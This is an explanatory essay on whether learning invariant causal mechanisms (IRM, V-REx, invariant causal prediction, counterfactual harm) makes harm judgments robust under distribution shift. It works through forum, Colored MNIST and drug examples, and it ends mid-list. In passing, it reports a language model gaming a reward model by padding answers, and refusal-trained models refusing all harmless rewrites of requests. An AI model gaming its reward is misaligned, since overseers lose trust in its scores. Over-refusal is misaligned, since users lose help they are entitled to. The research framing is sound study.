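# Can learning invariant causal mechanisms make harm-avoidance robust to distribution shift?

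## Harm judgments and why they fail in new conditions

Many machine-learning systems judge whether something is harmful, or how harmful it is. Some flag abusive comments, some refuse dangerous requests, and some recommend medical treatments. All of them learn these judgments from examples that come from particular sources, such as one news site's readers, one hospital's patients, or one company's file of dangerous prompts. The judgments often get worse, sometimes much worse, under distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. One proposed remedy is to have a system learn only the relationships that hold across many training settings, on the theory that these reflect causes and will therefore hold in new settings too.

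### Three tasks

A toxicity classifier reads a comment and outputs a probability that it is toxic, and a platform flags comments that score above some threshold. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on 160,000 comments from news sites. The model misclassified 5.35% of test comments overall, but its error rate was about 20 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no identity group. The pattern of errors showed that the model treated the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. For example, it gave "His skin is white like the Clintons" a 91% probability of being toxic. When Surana ran the same classifier on social media posts, its AUC (the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one) fell from 0.940 to 0.564, where 0.5 is equivalent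 to random guessing.

Large language models have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four of them on hateful sentence templates, changing only the name of the targeted group. The change altered the worst model's verdict on 10.5% of templates and the best model's on 0.9%. All four scored above 95% on the full test set.

Developers also need harm judgments about requests and responses. A reward model learns to score responses from people's choices between them, and the developer then trains a language model to score well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that people gave their feedback on one set of responses, but the training then produces different ones, for which the score may no longer reflect quality. If the reward model has learned that people tend to prefer long answers, the language model can raise its score by padding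 its answers.

Refusing a request is a yes-or-no harm judgment. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to refuse harmful requests, then rewrote those requests to keep only the harmless part. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet became a question about opening one legally. Before the training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. After training on harmful examples alone, it refused all of them. Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training, with four times the weight of the harmful ones, reduced refusals only to 71%. Phrases like "can you help me" had appeared alongside harmful intent in the training data, and the model had learned to refuse in response to them.

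These rewrites are a very hard test because they copy the wording of the training data. The best systems now do well on more ordinary trick prompts. For example, a guard model (a separate classifier that screens prompts) in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flags 4% of a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?"

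A wrong judgment about a treatment or other action can injure someone directly. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts that an outside test at a large academic hospital found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a treatment policy validated in one hospital may fail in another with different documentation or staffing.

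Simulations let researchers increase the shift gradually. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), an ordinary learned policy had a harm rate of 8.9% on simulated patients with no shift. The rate rose to 29.1% when an adversary chose the worst disease dynamics for that policy. A policy trained on varying dynamics stayed at or below 1.7% throughout, so safer treatment was possible under the same conditions. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) points out that a policy that is optimal for one population can do arbitrarily badly on another.

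### What a system learns, and what can change

The training distribution is the process that generates the examples: how often each kind of input turns up, and how often each kind gets each label. Usually it is a mixture of several environments, meaning settings in which someone collected data, such as a forum, a hospital, a year or a style of prompt. Ordinary training ignores the boundaries between them. It pools all $n$ examples and looks for the rule $f$ with the lowest average error,

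$$\frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n},$$

where $x_1$ is the first input, $y_1$ its correct label and $\ell$ a measure of how wrong the answer is. The technical name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a good reason for a label from a lucky correlate of it. A spurious feature is a correlate of the unlucky sort: it predicts the label in the training data through a relationship that can change elsewhere.

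A causal mechanism, by contrast, is the process by which a variable's direct causes produce its value. A structural causal model describes a whole system as a list of mechanisms, one per variable, each with some random noise. In symbols, the probability of any state of the system splits into one factor per variable,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_D) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid \text{direct causes of } x_i).$$

An intervention replaces one or more of the factors. Müller, Schmier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms*, build on the principle that the remaining factors then stay unchanged. If environments differ only by interventions that leave the label's factor unchanged, a rule based on the label's direct causes carries over to every environment, which is the reason to hope for invariance.

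How much that helps depends on what changed. Write $P(X)$ for how often each input occurs and $P(Y \mid X)$ for how often an input gets a given label. In covariate shift, only $P(X)$ changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. In harm detection, the same shift happens when people start using new slang for an old insult. The comment is as abusive as before, but the classifier was not trained on the word.

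In correlation shift, a spurious feature changes its relationship to the label. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) gives the example of a model that may mistake blond men for women if most men in its training photographs have dark hair.

Concept shift is a change in the labeling rule itself, so that the same input now deserves a different answer. It is the worst of the three kinds of shift because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs (*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, 2023). It can result from a change of judge as well as from the passage of time. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) cite the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life," which four of five annotators found positive and the fifth found very negative. They also give a lower bound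 on the accuracy lost by using one rule for everybody. Suppose that, given a judge's background, the most likely label is always more probable than the second most likely by at least $\gamma$. Suppose also that two randomly drawn backgrounds call for different labels at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. Then the best single rule is less accurate than the best rule that takes background into account, by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the loss is at least six percentage points, which more data cannot recover.

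Real failures tend to mix these kinds of shift. Surana's classifier was trained on news comments and tested on social media posts, which changed the inputs. The posts were also labeled differently, with only hate speech counted as toxic and everything short of it counted as harmless. Some of the fall to 0.564 therefore comes from the change in labeling, which better training on the news comments could not have prevented.

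### Two forums, and then a third

An invented example shows how ordinary training goes wrong even with unlimited data. Forums A and B are the same size. On both, half the comments contain an insult. Insults make comments abusive, though imperfectly: 75% of comments with an insult are abusive, and so are 25% of comments without one. People who post abuse on these forums also like to pick on a particular identity group. On forum A, 80% of abusive comments mention the group and 20% of harmless ones do. On forum B the figures are 90% and 10%. As a structural causal model:

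- insult ← a coin flip
- abusive ← same as insult, reversed with probability 0.25
- mention ← same as abusive, reversed with probability $p$

Only $p$ differs between forums. It is 0.2 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.9 on a third forum, C. Members of the group gather on C to talk about their own lives, so 90% of harmless comments there mention the group, compared with only 10% of abusive ones.

Here is how often each type of comment is abusive, first in the pooled data from A and B and then on C.

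| The comment contains | Abusive on A and B, pooled | Abusive on C |
|---|---|---|
| insult and mention | 94% | 25% |
| insult only | 35% | 96% |
| mention only | 65% | 4% |
| neither | 6% | 75% |

A classifier that learns from the pooled data will reproduce the middle column. In a logistic model, which adds up evidence for and against abuse, an insult raises the score by 1.10 and the absence of one lowers it by 1.10. For a mention of the group, the figure is 1.73. The mention therefore decides the result whenever the two disagree, and the classifier flags every comment that mentions the group and no others. It is right 85% of the time on A and B, whereas a rule based only on insults would be right 75% of the time, so it is a success by the standard of ERM.

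On forum C, the same classifier is right 10% of the time. Of every 1,000 comments there, 500 are abusive, and it leaves 450 of those up. It also flags 450 of the 500 harmless comments, nearly all of them from people talking about themselves. The insult rule is still right 75% of the time.

Forum C is an extreme case, but a smaller shift would also make the pooled rule less accurate than the insult rule. This happens whenever mentions match abuse less than 75% of the time, and on forum A they match only 80% of the time. More data from A and B wouldn't help, since the percentages above already assume unlimited data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same effect numerically. When a spurious correlation changes sign, the error of an ERM model rises about 18-fold, and the ratio does not shrink as the training set grows.

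The forum percentages come from an experiment with images. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) colored handwritten digits red or green so that color predicted the label better than shape did, then reversed the colors at test time. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 87.4% in training to 17.1% in testing. Real comments contain similar correlations. In the news comments used in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020), annotators had marked about 28% of comments about Black identity as toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments. Adragna and colleagues expect the link between Black identity and toxicity labels to be strong on a white supremacist forum and far weaker on one that welcomes diversity.

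In the training data, a mention signals abuse with 80% reliability on A and 90% on B, so its reliability may also differ elsewhere. Pooling the data hides this difference. An insult signals abuse with 75% reliability on both. An invariant predictor is a rule based on features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, as with the insult rule here. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the best-known method for finding such rules, looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

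The table also shows why correlation shift and concept shift are easy to confuse. C has the same standards as the training forums, but it can appear not to, because a comment with both an insult and a mention is abusive 94% of the time in training and 25% of the time on C. When comments are grouped by insults alone, the share that is abusive is the same on all three forums. If C's moderators had decided that insults are fine, no way of describing the text would have removed the difference.

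### What would have to be true

The example is set up to favor learning invariant causal mechanisms. In other cases, whether this approach can make harm judgments robust depends on four conditions.

An invariant rule can be learned only if one exists. Müller and colleagues state that generalizing to unseen environments is impossible without assumptions, and they assume that the mechanism producing the label never changes. Even then, the rule may be impossible to learn if some causes go unrecorded, a problem that *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) analyzes formally. Suppose insults between friends aren't abusive, and forum C has more friends among its users. The full mechanism is the same on every forum, but insults are less often abusive on C, and a classifier given only the text can't account for the difference.

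The rule also has to be identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the available kind would single it out. If $p$ had been 0.1 on both A and B, mentions would have looked as stable as insults and been more useful, so even unlimited data from A and B would not have singled out the rule based on insults.

An invariant rule has to be learnable in practice, with finite data and computing power. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) constructs problems in which an invariant rule exists by design but is hard to find. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, defends invariance in *Against All Likelihood* but concedes that the method is computationally hard and that evidence of its superiority to ERM has been limited.

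The rule also has to amount to a judgment of harm, and invariance alone does very little to guarantee that. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a rule using no features at all is invariant too, though it is of little use. A subtler failure would occur if moderators everywhere deleted swearing whether or not it hurt anyone. A swearword detector would then be very stable, but it would measure the moderators' habits rather than harm.

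Researchers hold roughly four views. Lopez-Paz and others in the invariance tradition think that relationships that stay the same across environments are the best guide to what will hold in new ones. A second group argues that avoiding harm requires a causal model in any case, because harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Defenders of ordinary training reply that empirical risk minimization (ERM) will find the stable relationships on its own, given enough varied data. A fourth group doubts that there is a fixed rule for what counts as harm, since norms differ and change.

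## The case for learning what stays the same across environments

A barometer's reading predicts storms well until someone turns the needle by hand, but air pressure still predicts them because it causes them. The economist Trygve Haavelmo formalized this stability of causal rules in 1943, and economists call it autonomy.

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) points out that the proof takes one line. Once the causes are known, the distribution of the target $Y$ depends only on its mechanism and noise, and by assumption neither has changed.

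That explains why a causal rule is stable, but other features may predict better, as mentions of the identity group did on forums A and B. The reason to give them up is the worst case. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, give a short proof for targets with additive noise. Suppose a rule $f$ disagrees with the causal mechanism on some combination of inputs $a$. In an environment where an intervention sets the inputs to $a$, the rule's expected squared error is

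$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise}) + \big(f_{\text{causal}}(a) - f(a)\big)^2 .$$

The causal rule has only the noise term, there and in every other such environment. So any other rule has a larger worst-case error.

The proof assumes that every combination of inputs can occur, which is a strong assumption for most prediction problems. It is more plausible for harm judgments, because people who post abuse or want dangerous instructions search for inputs that the system misjudges.

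A stable rule can use variables other than causes. Müller and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement of $Y$, which is an effect of $Y$ but still worth using if the measuring device works identically everywhere. The number of user complaints about a comment could serve as such a measurement of abuse if users everywhere complained about the same things. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) treats invariance as a more general principle than causal discovery, useful even when nobody trusts a particular causal model. This matters for text because nobody can list the causes of a harm label in advance. Bing and colleagues prove that invariance alone cannot recover hidden causes from raw observations, but add that robust prediction doesn't require recovering them.

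### Invariant causal prediction

Haavelmo reasoned from causes to invariance. According to Bühlmann, nobody explored the opposite direction until Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used invariance to find causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. List every subset of the candidate features, including the empty one.
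2. For each subset, test whether its relation to the target is the same in all environments. Reject the subset if the test detects a difference.
3. Return the features that appear in every subset that survived.

One version of the test fits a regression to all but one environment and checks whether its errors on the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. A faster version fits a single regression to the pooled data, then compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments.

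The third step limits how often the method reports a false cause. If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time, the set of true direct causes passes its test with at least 95% probability. When it passes, the intersection can contain only true direct causes. So the method reports a false cause at most 5% of the time, and the researcher doesn't need to know what changed between environments. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) states that the equation for the target must stay the same across environments, while the distribution of the features may change.

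The two forums from the earlier example show how cautious this method is. Two of the four subsets of features pass the test. Insults alone pass because 75% of comments with an insult are abusive on both forums, and the empty subset passes because half of all comments are abusive on both. Mentions alone fail because 80% of comments with a mention are abusive on A and 90% on B. Insults and mentions together also fail, because 92% of comments with both are abusive on A and 96% on B. No feature belongs to both passing subsets, so the method returns no features.

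Suppose we add a forum D, where 80% of comments contain an insult. Then 65% of its comments are abusive, so the empty subset fails and the method returns "insult." In general, the method needs environments that change the causes as well as the spurious features. Peters and colleagues prove that it finds every direct cause in a linear Gaussian system if there is an intervention on each feature, and that under some causal structures a single well-placed intervention is enough. With only one environment, it always returns no features.

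In their simulations, Peters and colleagues drew 100 random causal systems and generated 1,000 data sets from each. Their method, invariant causal prediction, kept its false discoveries within the 5% limit in every system, whereas every rival method reached 40% or more in some systems. This caution made it less successful at recovering the exact set of causes. It was the best method for doing so in 23 of the 100 systems, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which exploits noise that isn't bell-shaped.

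A bigger obstacle for harm detection is the number of subsets to consider, which exceeds a billion for just thirty features. When Peters and colleagues applied the method to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, they first narrowed the candidates to ten per target and then considered subsets of at most three. Text is harder still because a single word is rarely a cause of anything, so a method for text has to construct its features as well as choose among them.

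### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to do that. It splits a predictor into two parts: a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. Write $R^e$ for the average error in environment $e$. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

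The sum is ordinary training error. The constraint rules out any representation for which the best classifier differs between environments. On forums A and B, a representation that includes mentions violates the constraint because the best weight for a mention differs between the two. A representation of insults alone satisfies it. An empty representation also satisfies it, but IRM chooses the most accurate rule that meets the constraint, and the rule based on insults is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the empty representation. IRM therefore gives an answer in this case, while invariant causal prediction does not.

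For the usual classification loss and an unrestricted classifier, the constraint amounts to a statement of conditional independence, as Lopez-Paz notes:

$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X),$$

where $E$ is the environment. In the example, it means that for someone who already knows whether a comment contains an insult, learning which forum it came from gives no further information about whether it is abusive.

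The constraint is very hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for each environment every time the representation changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, and their route there explains what the practical method can miss. The obvious penalty is the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier. It behaves badly: as the representation shrinks a spurious feature toward zero, the best classifier grows to compensate, so the penalty stays large until the feature vanishes entirely and then drops suddenly. Training by small steps would never find the drop. They chose instead to measure how far $w$ is from satisfying the condition for an optimum, namely that the slope of the error is zero. Then they noticed that $w$ and $\Phi$ are partly redundant, since doubling one and halving the other leaves the predictions unchanged. That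 let them fix $w$ at the number 1 and put all the learning into $\Phi$. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training with equal weight on each environment. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on invariance. The penalty is zero when scaling all of the model's scores slightly up or down by a common factor would not reduce the error in any environment.

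In the pooled data, a classifier that uses only mentions gives a mention 1.73 points of evidence. The best value is 1.39 on forum A and 2.20 on forum B, so shrinking the scores by 20% would reduce the error on A, and increasing them by 27% would reduce it on B. IRMv1 penalizes both discrepancies. An insult is worth 1.10 points on both forums, so a classifier that uses only insults has a penalty of zero.

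The approximation checks only whether overall scaling would improve the classifier in a given environment, so a rule can pass without being invariant. Later theorems about the method's failures rely on this gap. For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a rule that is invariant in training is invariant everywhere, provided the training environments are numerous and varied enough. With $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$ (roughly, the number of separate features it keeps), the theorem needs about $d - r + d/r$ environments. For ten inputs, that is 19 environments if $r = 1$ and 7 if $r = 5$. They had no equivalent theorem for neural networks, though two environments were often enough in their experiments.

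### Equalizing errors with V-REx

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, proposed a simpler penalty. V-REx minimizes

$$\sum_{e} R^e(\theta) + \beta \operatorname{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $m$ for the number of environments. IRM compares the best classifiers in different environments. V-REx only compares how large the errors are.

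The motivation is extrapolation. The rule based on mentions is wrong 10% of the time on forum B and 20% on forum A. If conditions kept changing in the same direction, its error would keep rising to 30%, 40% and beyond. Forum C, where it is wrong 90% of the time, fits this trend. The insult rule is wrong 25% of the time on both A and B, so its extrapolated error stays at 25%, which matches its error on C.

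A more familiar kind of robust training, which minimizes the error in the worst training environment, would not help here. It would select the mention rule, whose worst training error is 20%, over the insult rule, whose worst is 25%. V-REx selects the insult rule once $\beta$ is large enough (above 80, if the loss is the error rate), because that rule's training errors, though higher, are equal across environments.

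Krueger and colleagues proved that equal errors across environments can be enough to identify the causal mechanism, assuming that the data include all the causes, that environments differ by interventions on the inputs, and that the target is equally noisy throughout. V-REx also has an advantage over IRM under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. Every rule based on all the inputs then counts as invariant, so IRM has nothing to correct. V-REx still penalizes a model that does badly on the kinds of input that are common in one environment and rare in another.

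### A case where the methods disagree

The assumption about noise matters a great deal, as an example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows. Each environment has a noise level $e$, and three variables arise in order:

- $X_1 \leftarrow$ Gaussian noise with variance $e^2$
- $Y \leftarrow X_1 +$ Gaussian noise with variance $e^2$
- $X_2 \leftarrow Y +$ Gaussian noise with variance 1

The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause, $X_1$, and its effect, $X_2$. A regression on both gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(e^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $e^2/(e^2+1)$, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 in the noisy environment ($e = 2$) and 0.8 and 0.2 in the quiet one ($e = 0.5$). The weight in a regression on $X_2$ alone also changes, from 0.89 in the noisy environment to 0.33 in the quiet one. Only a regression on $X_1$ alone has the same weight, 1, in both.

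For the rule fitted at $e = 2$, substituting the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ gives a prediction error of 0.2 times the noise in $Y$ minus 0.8 times the noise in $X_2$, so the expected squared error is $0.04e^2 + 0.64$. The causal rule, $\hat Y = X_1$, has an expected squared error of $e^2$. The table compares both with a third rule, which copies $X_2$. In the last two columns, $e$ is 2, but something has broken the link between $Y$ and $X_2$.

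| Rule | $e = 0.5$ | $e = 2$ | $X_2$ stuck at 0 | $X_2$ stuck at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: $X_1$ | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fitted at $e=2$: $0.2X_1 + 0.8X_2$ | 0.65 | 0.8 | 6.56 | 6,407 |
| Copy the effect: $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10,008 |

The fitted rule is five times as accurate as the causal one where it was trained, but its error is more than twice as large in the quieter environment.

If only the noise level could change, the fitted rule would be the better choice. Its error is 0.4 higher than the causal rule's in the quiet environment but 3.2 lower in the noisy one, and at $e = 10$ its error is 4.64, compared with 100 for the causal rule. The case for the causal rule rests on the last two columns. Arjovsky and colleagues count any change to the equation for $X_2$ as a possible environment, and under such changes the fitted rule's error has no upper limit. Similarly, user complaints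 are good evidence of abuse until the platform redesigns its complaint form or a group organizes to report its opponents. Choosing between the rules therefore requires a guess about which parts of the system will change.

IRM finds the causal rule here. With one environment at $e = 2$ and another at $e = 0.5$, the only linear rules with an IRMv1 penalty of zero in both are the causal rule and the rule that always predicts zero. Always predicting zero gives twice the error of the causal rule, so the first term of the objective eliminates it.

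V-REx does the opposite, because the causal rule's errors, 4 and 0.25, have a variance of 3.5, while the fitted rule's errors, 0.8 and 0.65, have a variance of about 0.006 and are smaller on average. Although V-REx is meant to avoid spurious features, as $\beta$ grows it moves toward a rule that uses only the spurious feature. That rule copies $X_2$, and it is the only linear rule whose error is the same at every noise level. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that V-REx did poorly, and IRM well, in simulations where the noise in $Y$ varied between environments. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that any method that infers causes from equal errors needs the causal rule's error to be constant across environments, while methods that compare the rules themselves do not.

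Invariant causal prediction fails more safely. Its test also compares the size of errors, so it rejects every candidate, including the true cause, and returns no causes.

Harm labels may well violate the equal-noise assumption. Annotators are likely to agree more about threats on a gaming forum than about irony on a political one, and V-REx would then penalize the difference in error between the two forums, even though the difference comes from label noise.

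### Colored MNIST

The forum percentages come from Colored MNIST, the 2019 experiment that made IRM well known and is now mainly of historical interest. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels at random, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. Shape corresponds to insults in the forum example, and color corresponds to mentions. Color matched the label at the same rates as mentions match abuse on forums A, B and C, with C as the test environment. IRM had to learn to ignore color using only the difference between the 80% and 90% match rates in the two training environments.

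| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training on gray digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

The V-REx figures come from Krueger and colleagues, who reused the IRM settings. Both methods came within about six points of a network trained on images without color. The experiment showed that two environments can contain enough information to remove a spurious feature.

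The Colored MNIST experiment was weaker evidence that the methods are reliable. IRM and V-REx both have settings, such as the penalty weight, that someone must choose, and Krueger and colleagues mark some of the Colored MNIST results as tuned on the test environment, which is unknown in real use. When they chose settings using only the training environments, on another version of the task from the DomainBed benchmark suite, ordinary training scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%, all barely above chance. They also tried 340 random combinations of settings on variants with covariate shift. In the harder conditions, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx did so in between 2% and 24% of trials, depending on the variant. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reran the original experiment with further variations and found failures of IRMv1 itself.

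Statisticians have since proved stronger guarantees for the linear case. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) describes a 2024 estimator, Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares, which has an error bound and a proof that it selects the right variables. However, *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) notes that both the guarantees and the practical performance of such methods still depend on tuning the penalty well.

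### Where invariance should help most

Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students about when ordinary training should be enough. If people label inputs by looking at them, the input causes the label. As long as annotators everywhere judge in the same way, the relation between the two is stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of finding it. Comments labeled by readers fit this description. Medical data often doesn't. A tumor, for example, affects both the X-ray and the biopsy result, so the relation between image and diagnosis can change with the hospital or the scanner. By this argument, invariance should help a sepsis alarm more than a toxicity filter.

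The students also see why ordinary training can go wrong even on labeled text. A large network can fit its training examples in many ways. Training tends to settle on the simplest, and a spurious feature is often simpler than the real one. Detecting the name of an identity group, for example, is much easier than working out whether a sentence demeans that group. One student suggests treating groups of people as environments and requiring the best way to judge similar cases to be the same for every group. That would apply directly to Surana's classifier, whose errors were concentrated on comments mentioning particular groups.

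### Invariance as a sign of truth

Lopez-Paz makes a much broader argument. Language models learn by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of whatever the training text contains. He argues that this is the wrong standard for truth, because improbable things happen every day and a falsehood becomes probable if enough people repeat it. If a model's training text said often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model would meet its training objective by agreeing. A person would want to hear the same thing from teachers, newspapers and encyclopedias, and would dismiss a claim from one very large source if all the others contradicted it. People get second medical opinions for the same reason.

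Lopez-Paz takes the underlying idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined an objective fact as one that stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer or measuring method. In physics, the model case, an object's length depends on how fast the observer is moving, but the interval between two events in space-time does not, and physicists regard the interval as more real. A relationship can survive even when the things it originally related turn out not to exist. Augustin-Jean Fresnel derived his equations for reflected light from the idea that light is a vibration in an ether, and the equations are still correct even though there is no ether. Lopez-Paz concludes that a learning system should look for mechanisms that persist in this way. He adds the philosopher James Woodward's practical argument that a relationship is useful for controlling things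 only if it persists when someone intervenes.

The word "admissible" is the weak point, because nothing is invariant under every possible change and somebody has to decide which changes count. Lopez-Paz accepts that there is no recipe for this. Nozick answered that scientists discover the facts and the admissible transformations together, revising each in light of the other. That is a reasonable account of physics over three centuries, but it gives little guidance to a company choosing training data this year. People also adapt to the rules applied to them. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) recalls that the economist Robert Lucas made this objection to predicting a policy's effects from past behavior. People who post abuse adapt to filters, so a relationship that was stable across every past forum may break because a classifier has started to use it.

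Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM is limited and blames this partly on the labels. A label such as "toxic" carries only a few bits of information, and many different mechanisms would produce it, so it gives little indication of which one did. Language models write out their reasoning at length, so he proposes comparing a model's answers to the same question under different framings and keeping what they share. He names the scaling hypothesis as the main counterargument. It holds that with enough data, a model would see every correlation in every environment and would need no separate principle of invariance. He replies that the world keeps producing new environments.

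He also concedes that normative questions have no single objective core, and for them he recommends a different procedure that preserves the disagreement between people. His argument therefore applies best to the factual part of a harm judgment, such as whether a given dose of a drug is lethal. It gives much less support to a fixed rule for deciding which jokes are cruel.

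## The case that avoiding harm requires a causal model

Whether a drug saves lives is a factual question, and an invariant predictor might answer it correctly at every hospital. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that doctors also care whether the drug kills people who would have lived without it, which this answer leaves out. They adopt the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it.

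### Two drugs with the same survival rate

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A safe drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A risky drug cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either drug, 80% of patients survive, because half of those the safe drug doesn't cure recover anyway. Here are the average outcomes for 100 patients.

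| | Survivors | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug, would have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | – | – |
| Safe drug | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Risky drug | 80 | 40 | 10 |

The ten deaths in the last row assume that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated.

A predictor trained on many hospitals might learn that 80% of patients survive on each of two drugs, and be right at every new hospital too. The drugs differ in how patients' outcomes compare with what would have happened to the same patients without treatment, and nobody can observe one patient both treated and untreated. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: what tends to go with what, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened otherwise. Whether a drug harms patients is a question at the third level, so it can't be settled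 by survival rates, which belong to the second.

To measure harm, Richens and colleagues compare an action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment. Write $Y_a$ for the outcome a person would have under action $a$, and $U$ for how good the result is for that person. The expected harm in a context $x$, such as a patient's medical history, is

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid a,x] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, Y_{\bar a}) - U(a, x, Y_a)\} \,\big|\, x\big].$$

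Taking the maximum with zero means only losses count. Gains go into a separate measure, the expected benefit, so one patient's recovery can't cancel another's death. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, expected harm is the probability that a patient dies but would have lived under the default. That is 0 for the safe drug and 0.1 for the risky one. Harm can also be calculated after the event. A patient who died on the risky drug had an even chance of surviving without it, so the harm in that case is 0.5.

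Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in average utility over the default. Here both drugs gain 0.3, the safe one as 0.3 − 0 and the risky one as 0.4 − 0.1, so an agent that maximizes average utility has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues propose that it maximize a harm-penalized utility instead:

$$V = U - \lambda h.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how averse to harm the agent is. The agent will accept one more unit of expected harm only in return for at least $1+\lambda$ more units of expected benefit. The safe drug scores 0.8 and the risky drug scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so the agent prefers the safe drug whenever $\lambda$ is positive.

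Penalizing risk is no substitute for penalizing harm. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment for Alice, and the return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel and give Alice her $80 back. An assistant that penalizes variance won't make the $10 trade at any penalty strength, because variance includes market swings that Alice would have faced anyway. With a small penalty it enlarges the investment, and with a larger one it cancels, which costs Alice $20 on average. An assistant that penalizes harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the $10 trade once the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is above about 12. With a weaker penalty, it multiplies the investment by 20.

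### Why a score based on outcomes can fail

A developer might try to avoid counterfactuals by scoring deaths on the risky drug as worse than other deaths. Human feedback could have the same effect if raters marked down treatments they considered dangerous. Richens and colleagues call a score a factual objective if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. The rewards and reward models of standard machine learning are factual objectives.

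They call an action strictly harmful if some other available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their main theorems are about whether an agent will avoid such actions after a distribution shift:

- Theorem 2: an agent that maximizes harm-penalized utility, with any positive $\lambda$, never takes a strictly harmful action in any environment.
- Theorem 3: for an agent that maximizes the person's own expected utility, some shift makes a strictly harmful action optimal.
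- Theorem 4: the same is true of every factual objective, including one designed to discourage harm, as long as the agent has at least two alternatives to the default.

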